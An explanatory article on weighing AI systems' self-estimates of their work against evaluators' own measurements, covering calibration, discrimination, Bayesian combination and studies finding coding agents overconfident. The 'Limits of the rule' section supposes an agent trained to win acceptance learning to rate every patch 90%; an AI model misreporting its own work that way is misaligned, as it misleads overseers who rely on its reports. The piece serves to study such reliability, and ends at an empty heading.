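# How people weigh an AI system's own estimates against their own measurements

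## What are an AI system's self-reported estimates, and what are they weighed against?

AI systems can produce estimates about their own work. A chatbot can give a percentage chance that its answer is correct, and an assistant can estimate how many hours it saved. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps without a person guiding each one, can predict whether its program will work. The people who test or use these systems usually have their own evidence, such as test results, a colleague's second reading or a record of how long a job took. This evidence often disagrees with the system's estimate, and people then have to decide how much weight to give each.

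Software testing offers a simple example. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Hundreds of tests that the agent never sees then compare the copy with the original. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used these tasks but also required the agent to print a score for its own work, from 0 to 100, before stopping.

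Suppose an agent estimates that its program will pass 80% of a set of hidden tests. The evaluator has not run those tests yet, but the program passes nine of the twenty quick checks she wrote herself, which suggests a pass rate of about 45%. She could use either figure or one in between, and the right choice depends on how informative each source is.

### Three kinds of estimate

A self-reported estimate is a number or judgement that an AI system gives about its own answer, performance or contribution. An evaluator would check each of these three kinds of estimate differently.

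The simplest self-reported estimate is a model's confidence in a single answer. For example, a model might name the drug that interacts badly with another and give its confidence as 85%. Anyone with a reliable reference book can check whether the answer is right.

A performance estimate covers a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define theirs as the probability that an agent will succeed at a task, given the information available when it is asked. Success depends on a long sequence of reading files, editing them and running commands. They ask the agent for an estimate before the work starts, at set points during it, and again once the solution is finished. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, similarly distinguish confidence before an attempt from confidence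 after it. People can use the first to decide whether to attempt a task, which matters when a failed attempt costs money or does damage, and the second to decide whether to accept the result.

The agent's 80 is a performance estimate, but out of context it would be ambiguous. It could mean that the program will pass 80% of the hidden tests, or that there is an 80% chance that it will pass all of them. A program with one bug might be certain to pass 80% of the tests and have no chance of passing them all. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask for a score, so the evaluator can compare the 80 directly with the percentage of tests passed. A stated probability of success is harder to check because one outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. She would need to compare many such statements with their outcomes.

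Estimates of contribution concern the difference that the system made. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude read 100,000 conversations with its users and estimate two durations for each task: the time a professional would need without AI, and the time the work took with it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) computes the saving as

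time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI).

If Claude estimates that a task takes two hours without AI and thirty minutes with it, the time saving is 75%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, divides the time without AI by the time with it, which would give a speed-up of 4 for the same task. Contribution estimates are the hardest of the three to check because they depend on how long the person would have taken without AI, which usually nobody has observed.

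The term "self-reported" is a little loose here. Kaddour and colleagues use one instance of a model to do the task and another instance of the same model to judge its chances of success. In Anthropic's study, Claude reads transcripts of conversations that have already ended. The estimate still counts as the system's own because the same model, or a closely related one, produces both the work and the estimate.

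### How evaluators obtain the estimates

The most direct way to get an estimate from an AI system is to ask for one. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) prompts for a number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, repeats the prompt several times and averages the replies. Asking works with any system that can write, and Kaddour and colleagues, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, and Anthropic all got their figures this way, but the wording of the question can change the number. Most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt template, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so they cannot detect this effect.

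Evaluators can also read confidence from the model's output probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For open questions, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a two-step version. The model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true, and the probability of "true" rather than "false" becomes the confidence score.

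*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea to the stated confidence itself. The text runs as far as "0." and the evaluator looks at the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit d stands for the middle of its range, so the estimate is

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over d = 0 to 9.

If a model puts probability 0.5 on the digit 8, 0.3 on 9 and 0.2 on 7, then c = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.86. The printed text would show only the digit the model output.

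Many companies do not publish these token probabilities. As a rough substitute, an evaluator can ask the model the same question many times and measure the share of replies that agree. Token probabilities also describe only the next piece of text, so they do not directly give the chance that several hours of editing will produce a working program.

A separate classifier can produce the estimate too. While a model processes text, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small classifier, a linear probe, to predict from the hidden state h whether the answer is correct:

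p = σ(w·h + b).

Training on answers already marked right or wrong sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. One probe takes its reading before the model has solved the problem and another afterwards. The resulting number is a borderline case of a self-reported estimate, because the signal comes from inside the system but the weights used to interpret it come from graded answers.

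In practice, the choice of method depends largely on access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence. Of these, 11 need only the text that the model writes. The other 16 need access to its internals, so people outside the company can't use them on most commercial systems.

### What counts as an own measurement

An evaluator's own measurement is evidence they gathered without relying on the system's reports. Examples include the result of the hidden tests, a radiologist's independent reading of a scan that an AI system has also read, and a log of the minutes a developer spent on a job. An agent's report that its own tests all passed does not count, even if the evaluator can see the passing results, because the agent chose what to test. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, records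 the agent's final self-test and the hidden tests separately, so that one can be checked against the other.

People's own measurements vary widely in strength, and those in formal mathematics are among the strongest. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate grader then examines each submission in a clean environment, regardless of what the agent reported.

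Most evaluators have less data. Nine passes out of twenty checks give a pass rate of 45%, but even if the checks were drawn at random from all the checks one could write, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 66%. They probably weren't drawn at random, since the evaluator may have chosen awkward corner cases, which would make the program look worse than it is. Several failures may also come from one bug, in which case the twenty checks provide less information than twenty independent ones would. Agents' results also vary between attempts, so *Confident and Wrong* (2026) recommends at least three runs, with a confidence interval around the result.

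The tests can be faulty. Yang and colleagues write that some tests in earlier coding benchmarks require behaviour that the task description never mentioned, and some accept wrong solutions. In their own benchmark, an AI agent writes the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it does. They discard any test that the original program does not reliably pass, and any that a dummy program passes. This removes a lot of bad tests, but a finite set of inputs always leaves some behaviour unchecked. Yang and colleagues also warn that the share of tests passed is not a reliable guide to the share of the program that works. For example, fifty tests may cover one popular feature while only one covers the feature a customer needs.

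Graders also add uncertainty when grading takes judgement. Yang and colleagues had nine AI judges decide whether agents with internet access had cheated, for instance by looking up the original source code, and the judges often disagreed.

Measuring time saved is harder still. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the time with AI from logs by counting the ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message. A language model estimates the time without AI by reading the transcript, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check that model against. Nobody would have done some of the tasks without AI, so the hours counted as saved on them would never have been spent. A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by assigning tasks at random to be done with or without AI. METR notes that such trials are getting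 more expensive, because participants give up more and more by working without AI.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a self-reported estimate depends largely on two properties, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well a system's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. Psychologists often call this metacognitive sensitivity. A system can have either property without the other, as in these invented results for two systems that assessed the same ten claims.

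| Claim | True? | System A's confidence | System B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 85% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 85% |
| 8 | No | 60% | 85% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 85% |

System A is perfectly calibrated on this list because it gave every claim 60%, and six of the ten were true. But it has no discrimination, because it gave true and false claims the same number. Someone with time to check only half the list couldn't use A's estimates to choose which claims to check.

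System B is badly calibrated. Only one of the five claims it rated 85% likely to be true was true. But its discrimination is good, so a person who checked only those five claims would find all four errors.

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the actual success rate. For B that is 90% − 60%, or 30 percentage points, and for A it is zero. If the difference is negative, the system is underconfident. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both use this measure and find the AI agents they tested overconfident.

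Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so researchers also report the expected calibration error. They group the claims by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. B stated 95% confidence in one group, where all the claims were true, and 85% in the other, where 20% were true. The gaps are 5 and 65 points, which give an expected calibration error of 35 points.

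The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. B has 24 possible pairs of a true claim and a false one. The true claim has the higher confidence in 20 of them and the other 4 are ties, so B's AUROC is (20 + 2)/24, or about 0.92.

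According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret a confidence score, whereas zero sensitivity makes the score entirely uninformative.

Misreading is the easier fault to fix. Anyone who has seen B's record can learn to treat its 85% as a warning, but they can't tell from A's 60% which claims are false, however they interpret it.

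Ten claims are far too few to establish either property. If 60% of a system's claims are true overall, about 90% of batches of ten will contain four to eight true claims, so A's perfect match could easily be luck.

Calibration in this sense is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from faithful calibration, which is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty. A model could report its internal uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong far more often than it indicates, so an evaluator who has to accept or reject a program needs the first kind of calibration.

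### Too little weight and too much

The evaluator with her twenty checks might give the AI system's information too little weight relative to her own, which is called automation neglect, or too much, which is called automation bias. Both terms are defined relative to the Bayesian benchmark, the belief she would hold if she used all the available evidence correctly.

If the evaluator gives the self-estimate too much weight and releases the program because of the 80, its users may find that half of what they need does not work. The damage grows when the process is automatic. Kaddour and colleagues describe an arrangement in which solutions with a high self-estimate are accepted without human review and those with a low one go to a human reviewer. This saves a great deal of reviewing if the estimates are well calibrated, but if they are poor, bad work is accepted as fast as the agents can produce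 it.

The harm from giving the agent's estimate too little weight is harder to see. The agent may have tried far more inputs than the evaluator did, so its estimate can reflect parts of the program she didn't check. If she ignores it, she may do unnecessary testing or reject sound work.

Giving the agent's estimate too little weight can also lead her to trust the program too much. Suppose the agent had printed 30 while eighteen of her twenty checks passed. If she disregarded the agent's number, she would miss a warning and release a faulty program.

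## How much weight should an AI system's estimate get?

The right weight depends on how often similar estimates from the system have been correct and how much of the system's evidence the evaluator already has. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, accounts for both. The evaluator starts with her own odds and multiplies them by the strength of the system's statement as evidence, which she works out from past cases.

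### The rule in one example

Suppose a coding agent submits a patch, a change meant to fix a bug in a program. Half of the agent's patches are correct. The evaluator runs her own tests on this one and, from the results, estimates a 30% chance that it is correct. The agent estimates 90%, but only 60% of its past patches with that estimate were correct.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

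She then needs the likelihood ratio of the agent's statement, which is how much more probable the statement is if the patch is correct than if it is faulty. Say her records cover 200 patches, 100 of them correct and 100 faulty. The agent rated 100 of these patches at 90%, and 60 of those were correct. So it gave the 90% rating to 60 of the 100 correct patches and to 40 of the 100 faulty ones, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying gives

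0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64,

and odds of 0.64 are a probability of 0.64/1.64, or 39%.

If she accepted the agent's 90% rating as accurate, she would multiply her odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 instead of 1.5 and get 79%. If she ignored the rating, she would stay at 30%. The right answer is much closer to 30% because this agent rates many faulty patches at 90%.

A rating below 90% is also evidence. The agent gave one to 40 of the correct patches and 60 of the faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so such a rating would lower her estimate that a patch is correct from 30% to 22%.

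The 60% success rate means little without the agent's overall success rate. If 60% of all its patches were correct, those it rated at 90% would be no better than the rest, and the rating would have a likelihood ratio of 1. If 80% of all its patches were correct, the same rating would be evidence against the patch, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5/4, or about 0.38, and would lower her 30% to 14%.

The weight an agent's estimate deserves depends on how much more often the agent gives that estimate to correct patches than to faulty ones, not on the number itself. Another agent might give 60% to 90 of 100 correct patches and to only 10 of 100 faulty ones. Its "60%" would have a likelihood ratio of 9, which would justify raising the probability that a patch is correct from 30% to 79%.

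### Log-odds

Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding their logarithms. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The evaluator's 30% has log-odds of −0.85, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.5, is +0.41. Their sum, −0.44, converts back to a probability of 39%.

The log-odds scale makes it easier to see how strong a claim is. Moving from 50% to 59% adds about 0.36 to the log-odds, while moving from 90% to 99% adds 2.40, although both are increases of nine percentage points. The scale also gives "weight" a definite meaning: the number you multiply a source's log-odds by before adding them. The agent's stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20, but its record supports 0.41, so the right weight is about 0.18.

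Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. If only one flag is considered, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because the disease is rare. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1%.

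For the patch, the Bayesian benchmark is 39% if the tests and the agent's rating are independent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a similar benchmark for decisions, the expected performance of someone who perceives the available information perfectly and always chooses the best action. No real decision-maker can expect to do better with the same information. People often depart from the Bayesian benchmark. In an experiment in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), for example, the average user gave one AI prediction about half the weight of one private impression.

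Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, applied the rule to image labelling. A person named the object in a picture, and a classifier gave a probability for every possible label. The researchers recalibrated the classifier's probabilities to match how often such predictions had been right in the past. They then multiplied each label's probability by how often people had given the same answer as this person when that label was correct, such as how often they answered "dog" when the picture showed a bear.

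For one picture of a bear, the person answered "dog" and the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 86%. Recalibration lowered that to 78%, and combining it with the person's answer lowered it to 74%, so the combined answer was still "bear". Across one set of pictures, people were wrong 4.6% of the time, the classifier 6.1%, and the combination 2.9%. Kerrigan and colleagues could make the estimates they needed from as few as ten labelled pictures, partly because they started from reasonable assumptions about the error rates. They also assumed that the two sources were independent, and the dependence in their data appeared to be weak. That assumption doesn't suit an evaluator and an agent who work from the same test results.

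### The version for success rates

Many evaluators want to know a rate, such as how often an agent succeeds at a task. Suppose it succeeds in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%. Before the runs it forecast a higher rate, but on past tasks with the same forecast it succeeded 50% of the time on average, so the recalibrated forecast is 50%. If the evaluator judges this forecast to be worth ten runs, she can add ten imaginary runs with five successes:

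(9 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 14/30, or about 47%.

She can get the figure of ten from the agent's record. It depends on how widely the actual success rates varied among past tasks with the same forecast. If their standard deviation was s around a mean of p, the forecast is worth roughly

p(1 − p)/s² − 1 runs.

If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for unknown proportions, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points gives the forecast as much weight as about ten runs. A standard deviation of 5 points would give it the weight of 99 runs and make the estimate 49%, while 25 points would give it the weight of only three runs and make the estimate 46%.

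The forecast matters less as her own evidence grows. With 90 successes in 200 runs, the same ten imaginary runs would move the estimate from 45.0% to 45.2%. She also has to be sure that the agent made its forecast without seeing her results, or she would count them twice.

### When the sources share evidence

The patch example assumed that the evaluator's tests and the agent's rating were independent among correct patches, and also among faulty ones. Within each group, the agent must be no more likely to give 90% to patches that do well on her tests than to those that do badly.

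Suppose instead that she and the agent both relied only on the visible tests supplied with the task, and the agent read the results more favourably. Among patches with these results, the agent is as likely to give 90% to a faulty one as to a correct one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her estimate stays at 30%.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive the right weights when the overlap is only partial. In their model, the evidence on a yes-or-no question consists of many small, independent cues. The human has some of them, the AI system has some, and they may have some in common. Adding the log-likelihood ratios of the human's cues gives a total ℓ_H, and doing the same for the AI system gives ℓ_A. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the best combined log-odds are w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A, where

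w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A).

The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI system's cues that the human already has. The capabilities τ_H and τ_A are the number of cues the human and the AI system each have, multiplied by how informative a single cue is. With no overlap, both weights are 1 and the formula is plain addition.

Suppose the evaluator has 40 cues about the patch and the agent has 20, so τ_H is twice τ_A. Her log-odds are −0.85, and the agent's are +0.41 after recalibration. The result depends on how many of the agent's cues she already has.

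| Agent's cues she already has | λ | Weight on her evidence | Weight on the agent's | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 39% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 38% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30% |

The weight on her own estimate dips in the middle rows because both totals include the shared cues, and the formula adjusts both totals for them.

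Overlap matters more here when the two sources agree. If she and the agent are equally capable and both estimate 80%, the combined estimate should be 94% when their evidence is independent. Equal capability makes both weights 1/(1 + λ), so if they share half their cues, each weight is 2/3 and the combined estimate is 86%.

The formula can also give the human's estimate zero weight. This happens when the AI system has all of her evidence and more, for example because it ran her twenty checks along with a thousand others. Its recalibrated estimate should then replace hers.

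Treating overlapping sources as independent is called signal dependence neglect, and it can make a person less accurate than they would be without the AI system. Kong and colleagues show that someone who simply adds the two totals loses accuracy if λ is above 0.5 and τ_A is below (2λ − 1)τ_H. The loss can be small. For example, when λ is 0.9, τ_H is 1 and τ_A is 0.5, their formula gives an accuracy of 76.0% for the person alone and 75.3% with the AI system.

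They also estimated λ from ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI model's response. λ was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At 0.20 and equal capability, both weights should be 0.83, so plain addition would be close to right. Overlap is probably much higher when an evaluator and an agent read the same test output. A more capable model won't necessarily reduce the overlap, because if it picks up more cues at random from the same pool, the human will already have the same share of them on average.

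Similar reasoning applies to numerical estimates such as hours saved. Amin and colleagues split the AI system's estimate into a part that repeats the human's evidence and a part that is new, and only the new part should count. Suppose a developer estimates from her logs that an assistant saved her 2 hours, and the assistant's recalibrated estimate is 5 hours. Her estimate is twice as precise (its errors have half the variance). If the two estimates were independent and she had no other information, the best estimate would be their precision-weighted average, (2 × 2 + 1 × 5)/3 = 3 hours.

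If half of the assistant's evidence comes from the same logs as hers, its estimate of 5 hours is the average of her 2 hours and the 8 hours implied by its new evidence. The new evidence includes fewer cues, so its precision is only about 0.29, compared with 2 for her own estimate. Weighting 2 and 8 hours by these precisions gives an average of 2.75 hours.

### Why calibrated estimates are not enough

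Combining estimates can reduce accuracy even when every source is well calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident source. They prove that any such rule does worse than the least accurate source alone in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same source.

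The reason is that a calibrated estimate generally stops being calibrated once one knows what the other source estimated. In the patch example, the evaluator's 30% and the agent's recalibrated 60% can both be calibrated, yet the right answer is 39% if their evidence is independent and 30% if the agent only read the same tests. The evaluator can't tell from the two numbers which case she is in. The exception is a calibrated source that is completely certain, since no further information could change its answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

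Otherwise she needs either independent sources or a joint record of both. She could look up past patches for which her tests gave about 30% and the agent gave 90%, and count how many were correct. That count already reflects any overlap, so she wouldn't need to estimate λ. But it is hard to find enough patches that match on both numbers.

### When the less accurate system helps more

A system's confidence can be strong evidence only if it has good discrimination, meaning that it tends to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that discrimination can matter more than the system's accuracy.

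Consider a person who is right on 55% of questions and can get help from one of two AI systems. One is right 66% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The best she can do is always follow it, which makes her right 66% of the time. The other system is right only 55% of the time, but it is confident whenever it is right and unsure whenever it is wrong. She can follow it when it is confident and rely on herself otherwise, for an accuracy of

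0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 80%.

This assumes she does as well as usual on the questions the system gets wrong. If those questions are hard for her too, the advantage shrinks.

Real systems fall between these extremes. The best policy is then to follow the AI system when its actual success rate at the stated confidence is higher than one's own, and to keep one's own answer otherwise. For a person with constant accuracy c and a system with accuracy θ, Li and Steyvers calculate the final accuracy as

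c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (log-odds of c − log-odds of θ)/d − d/2.

d is the gap between the system's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers the questions the person answers herself, and the second covers those where she follows the system and it is right.

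In a test of the idea, 110 people watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and picked the most common of four colours. Each participant answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AI assistants, and could then revise. They did this 100 times and learned the correct answer after each trial. Before seeing the advice, they were right 55% of the time on average. The predictions below use that 55% in the formula.

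| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Predicted final accuracy | Observed final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The assistant with 55% accuracy helped people more than three of the four assistants with 66% accuracy. The differences were statistically significant, even with only 21 to 23 people per assistant. Unusually, participants got feedback after every trial, which let them learn how much to trust the assistant's confidence. Someone who never finds out which answers were right may gain less.

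Discrimination doesn't matter to someone who is only guessing. She should always follow the system, so she is better off with the more accurate one. It is unclear how often evaluators will have to choose between accuracy and discrimination, because accurate models often discriminate well. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open models, such as Llama-2, on a reading comprehension benchmark and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC. Exceptions included some Llama variants with low accuracy and high AUROC.

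### Limits of the rule

The rule depends on a record of past statements, and a short record leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the agent had rated only ten patches at 90% and six were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 31% to 83%. The final estimate for the new patch could then range from 16% to 68%. Even with 60 correct out of 100, that estimate could range from 30% to 49%.

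If the evaluator has no record for a particular kind of case, she can use a broader one. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) describes an estimator that predicts whether a human reviewer will confirm an AI system's classification of a business transaction. It uses past confirmation rates for the vendor, the category and the business, and substitutes the overall rate for any of these that are new. For a new agent, the evaluator could start with the record of similar agents and give it little weight. Without any relevant record, she has no sound basis for moving far from her own estimate.

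A long record can also mislead if the task changes. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) proves that probability bounds estimated from past cases converge on the true probabilities as the record grows. The simplest version of the proof assumes independent cases from the same distribution, and another version relaxes this assumption. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 measured on small bug fixes may be wrong for a redesign of a whole database, or for the same bug fixes after the developer updates the model.

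The third difficulty arises when a system has an incentive to misreport. Kong and colleagues assume that the AI system's message faithfully conveys its evidence. If the system exaggerates consistently, an evaluator with a record of its past estimates and their outcomes can correct for it. But that record can become misleading if the reports change in response to how people use them. Suppose a company accepts without review every patch that its agent rates at 90%, and trains the agent to get more patches accepted. The training could push the agent towards rating every patch at 90%. The rating would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it carried no information, but an evaluator who still used the old ratio of 1.5 would continue to give it weight.

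## How accurate are AI systems' estimates of their own work?

Most of the AI systems that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 overestimated their own success, in one case by 55 percentage points even when judging finished work. Their confidence was also often little higher on tasks they got right than on tasks they got wrong. The evidence comes almost entirely from programming and mathematics, where hidden tests or answer keys can show whether the system succeeded. Some recent results show the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, mostly underrated the programs it wrote.

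### Estimates made before the work

In their first and simplest test, Barkan and colleagues showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They warned each model in the prompt that claiming it could solve a task and then failing would be a very serious mistake. They separately had each model attempt the tasks and compared its average estimate with its success rate.

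All the Llama, GPT and Claude models were overconfident. Newer and larger models weren't generally better. Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama and GPT models.

The models ranked differently on discrimination. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, so their estimates gave some information about which tasks they would solve. Most Claude models did worse on this measure than several of the Llama and GPT models, although the more capable Claude models seemed to be catching up.

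Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning for this test. A reasoning model works through a problem in text that the user may not see, so it could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results may not carry over to the same models in normal use.

A second experiment tested whether models would correct their estimates after failing. Each model received nine offers in a row, each for one paid programming task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, and the model learned the result of every task it accepted. On average, it could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would break even.

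By the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above the true 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless became more selective, accepting only about half of the tasks by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved, but it was declining more of the tasks it had given lower estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

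In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before answering each maths problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. The 490 problems ranged from primary-school arithmetic to a competition for strong secondary-school students. The models came from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and had no special training for the task. Every model chose to solve more problems than it answered correctly in a separate attempt, and some chose to solve nearly every problem.

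This gap can arise without overconfidence, because a yes-or-no choice doesn't show how sure the model had to be before it said yes. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of solving each problem. It could reasonably attempt them all and would solve 60%. The share it attempted would then exceed its accuracy by 40 points, even though its estimates were correct.

The gap doesn't measure discrimination either. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could choose the right number of problems and still choose the wrong ones.

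### Estimates made during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates to improve once it had read the code and started work, because it would have more information. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an existing code base. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and had to estimate its chance of success after each one. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task.

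All ten models (counting different reasoning settings separately) were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which helped at first, but it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they worked. After submitting their work, the agents gave a final estimate, which discriminated significantly better than the first for four of the ten models.

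Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks: 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. The second instance of the model, which made the estimates, could read files but not run code. The table gives its average estimate at each stage of the work.

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch | Actual success rate |
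|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Gemini gave its finished patches a 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% of them worked. Its estimates before starting were even less accurate, averaging 99%, which means it gave nearly every task the same number regardless of difficulty.

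All three models' confidence fell as the work went on, then rose again when they saw a finished patch. At the 75% mark, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident, estimating a 17% chance of success when 27% of the patches succeeded. But its falling confidence did not indicate which patches would fail. Between the first and last checkpoints, its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 points on tasks that failed.

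The falling confidence contrasts with the rising confidence of the Sonnet models in the other experiment. The different models and tasks may be enough to explain this. But Barkan and colleagues also got their estimates from the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate instance to check the unfinished work for signs of confusion. That instance may have mistaken some incomplete work for bad work. Neither study can separate these explanations.

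### How much does a high estimate tell the evaluator?

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates were at best slightly higher for good patches than for bad ones. This table gives the AUROC at each point.

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
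| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

These figures are uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's estimates of finished patches runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so those estimates may have been no better than chance. All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

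A high estimate was also weak evidence of success at best. Across the three models, 72% of the patches that failed had received an estimate of at least 70%. Even if every successful patch had also received an estimate that high, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.72, or about 1.4. About 28% of all the patches succeeded, so a high estimate should raise an evaluator's probability that a patch succeeded from 28% to 35% at most.

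The AI systems' estimates for finished patches were less accurate than guessing 50% every time, which requires no information. The Brier score measures this accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.25, while the estimates scored 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude.

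A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work started about whether the attempt would succeed. An estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct, so an evaluator who treated the models as independent sources would usually have become more certain of a wrong answer.

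### Newer models and a case of underconfidence

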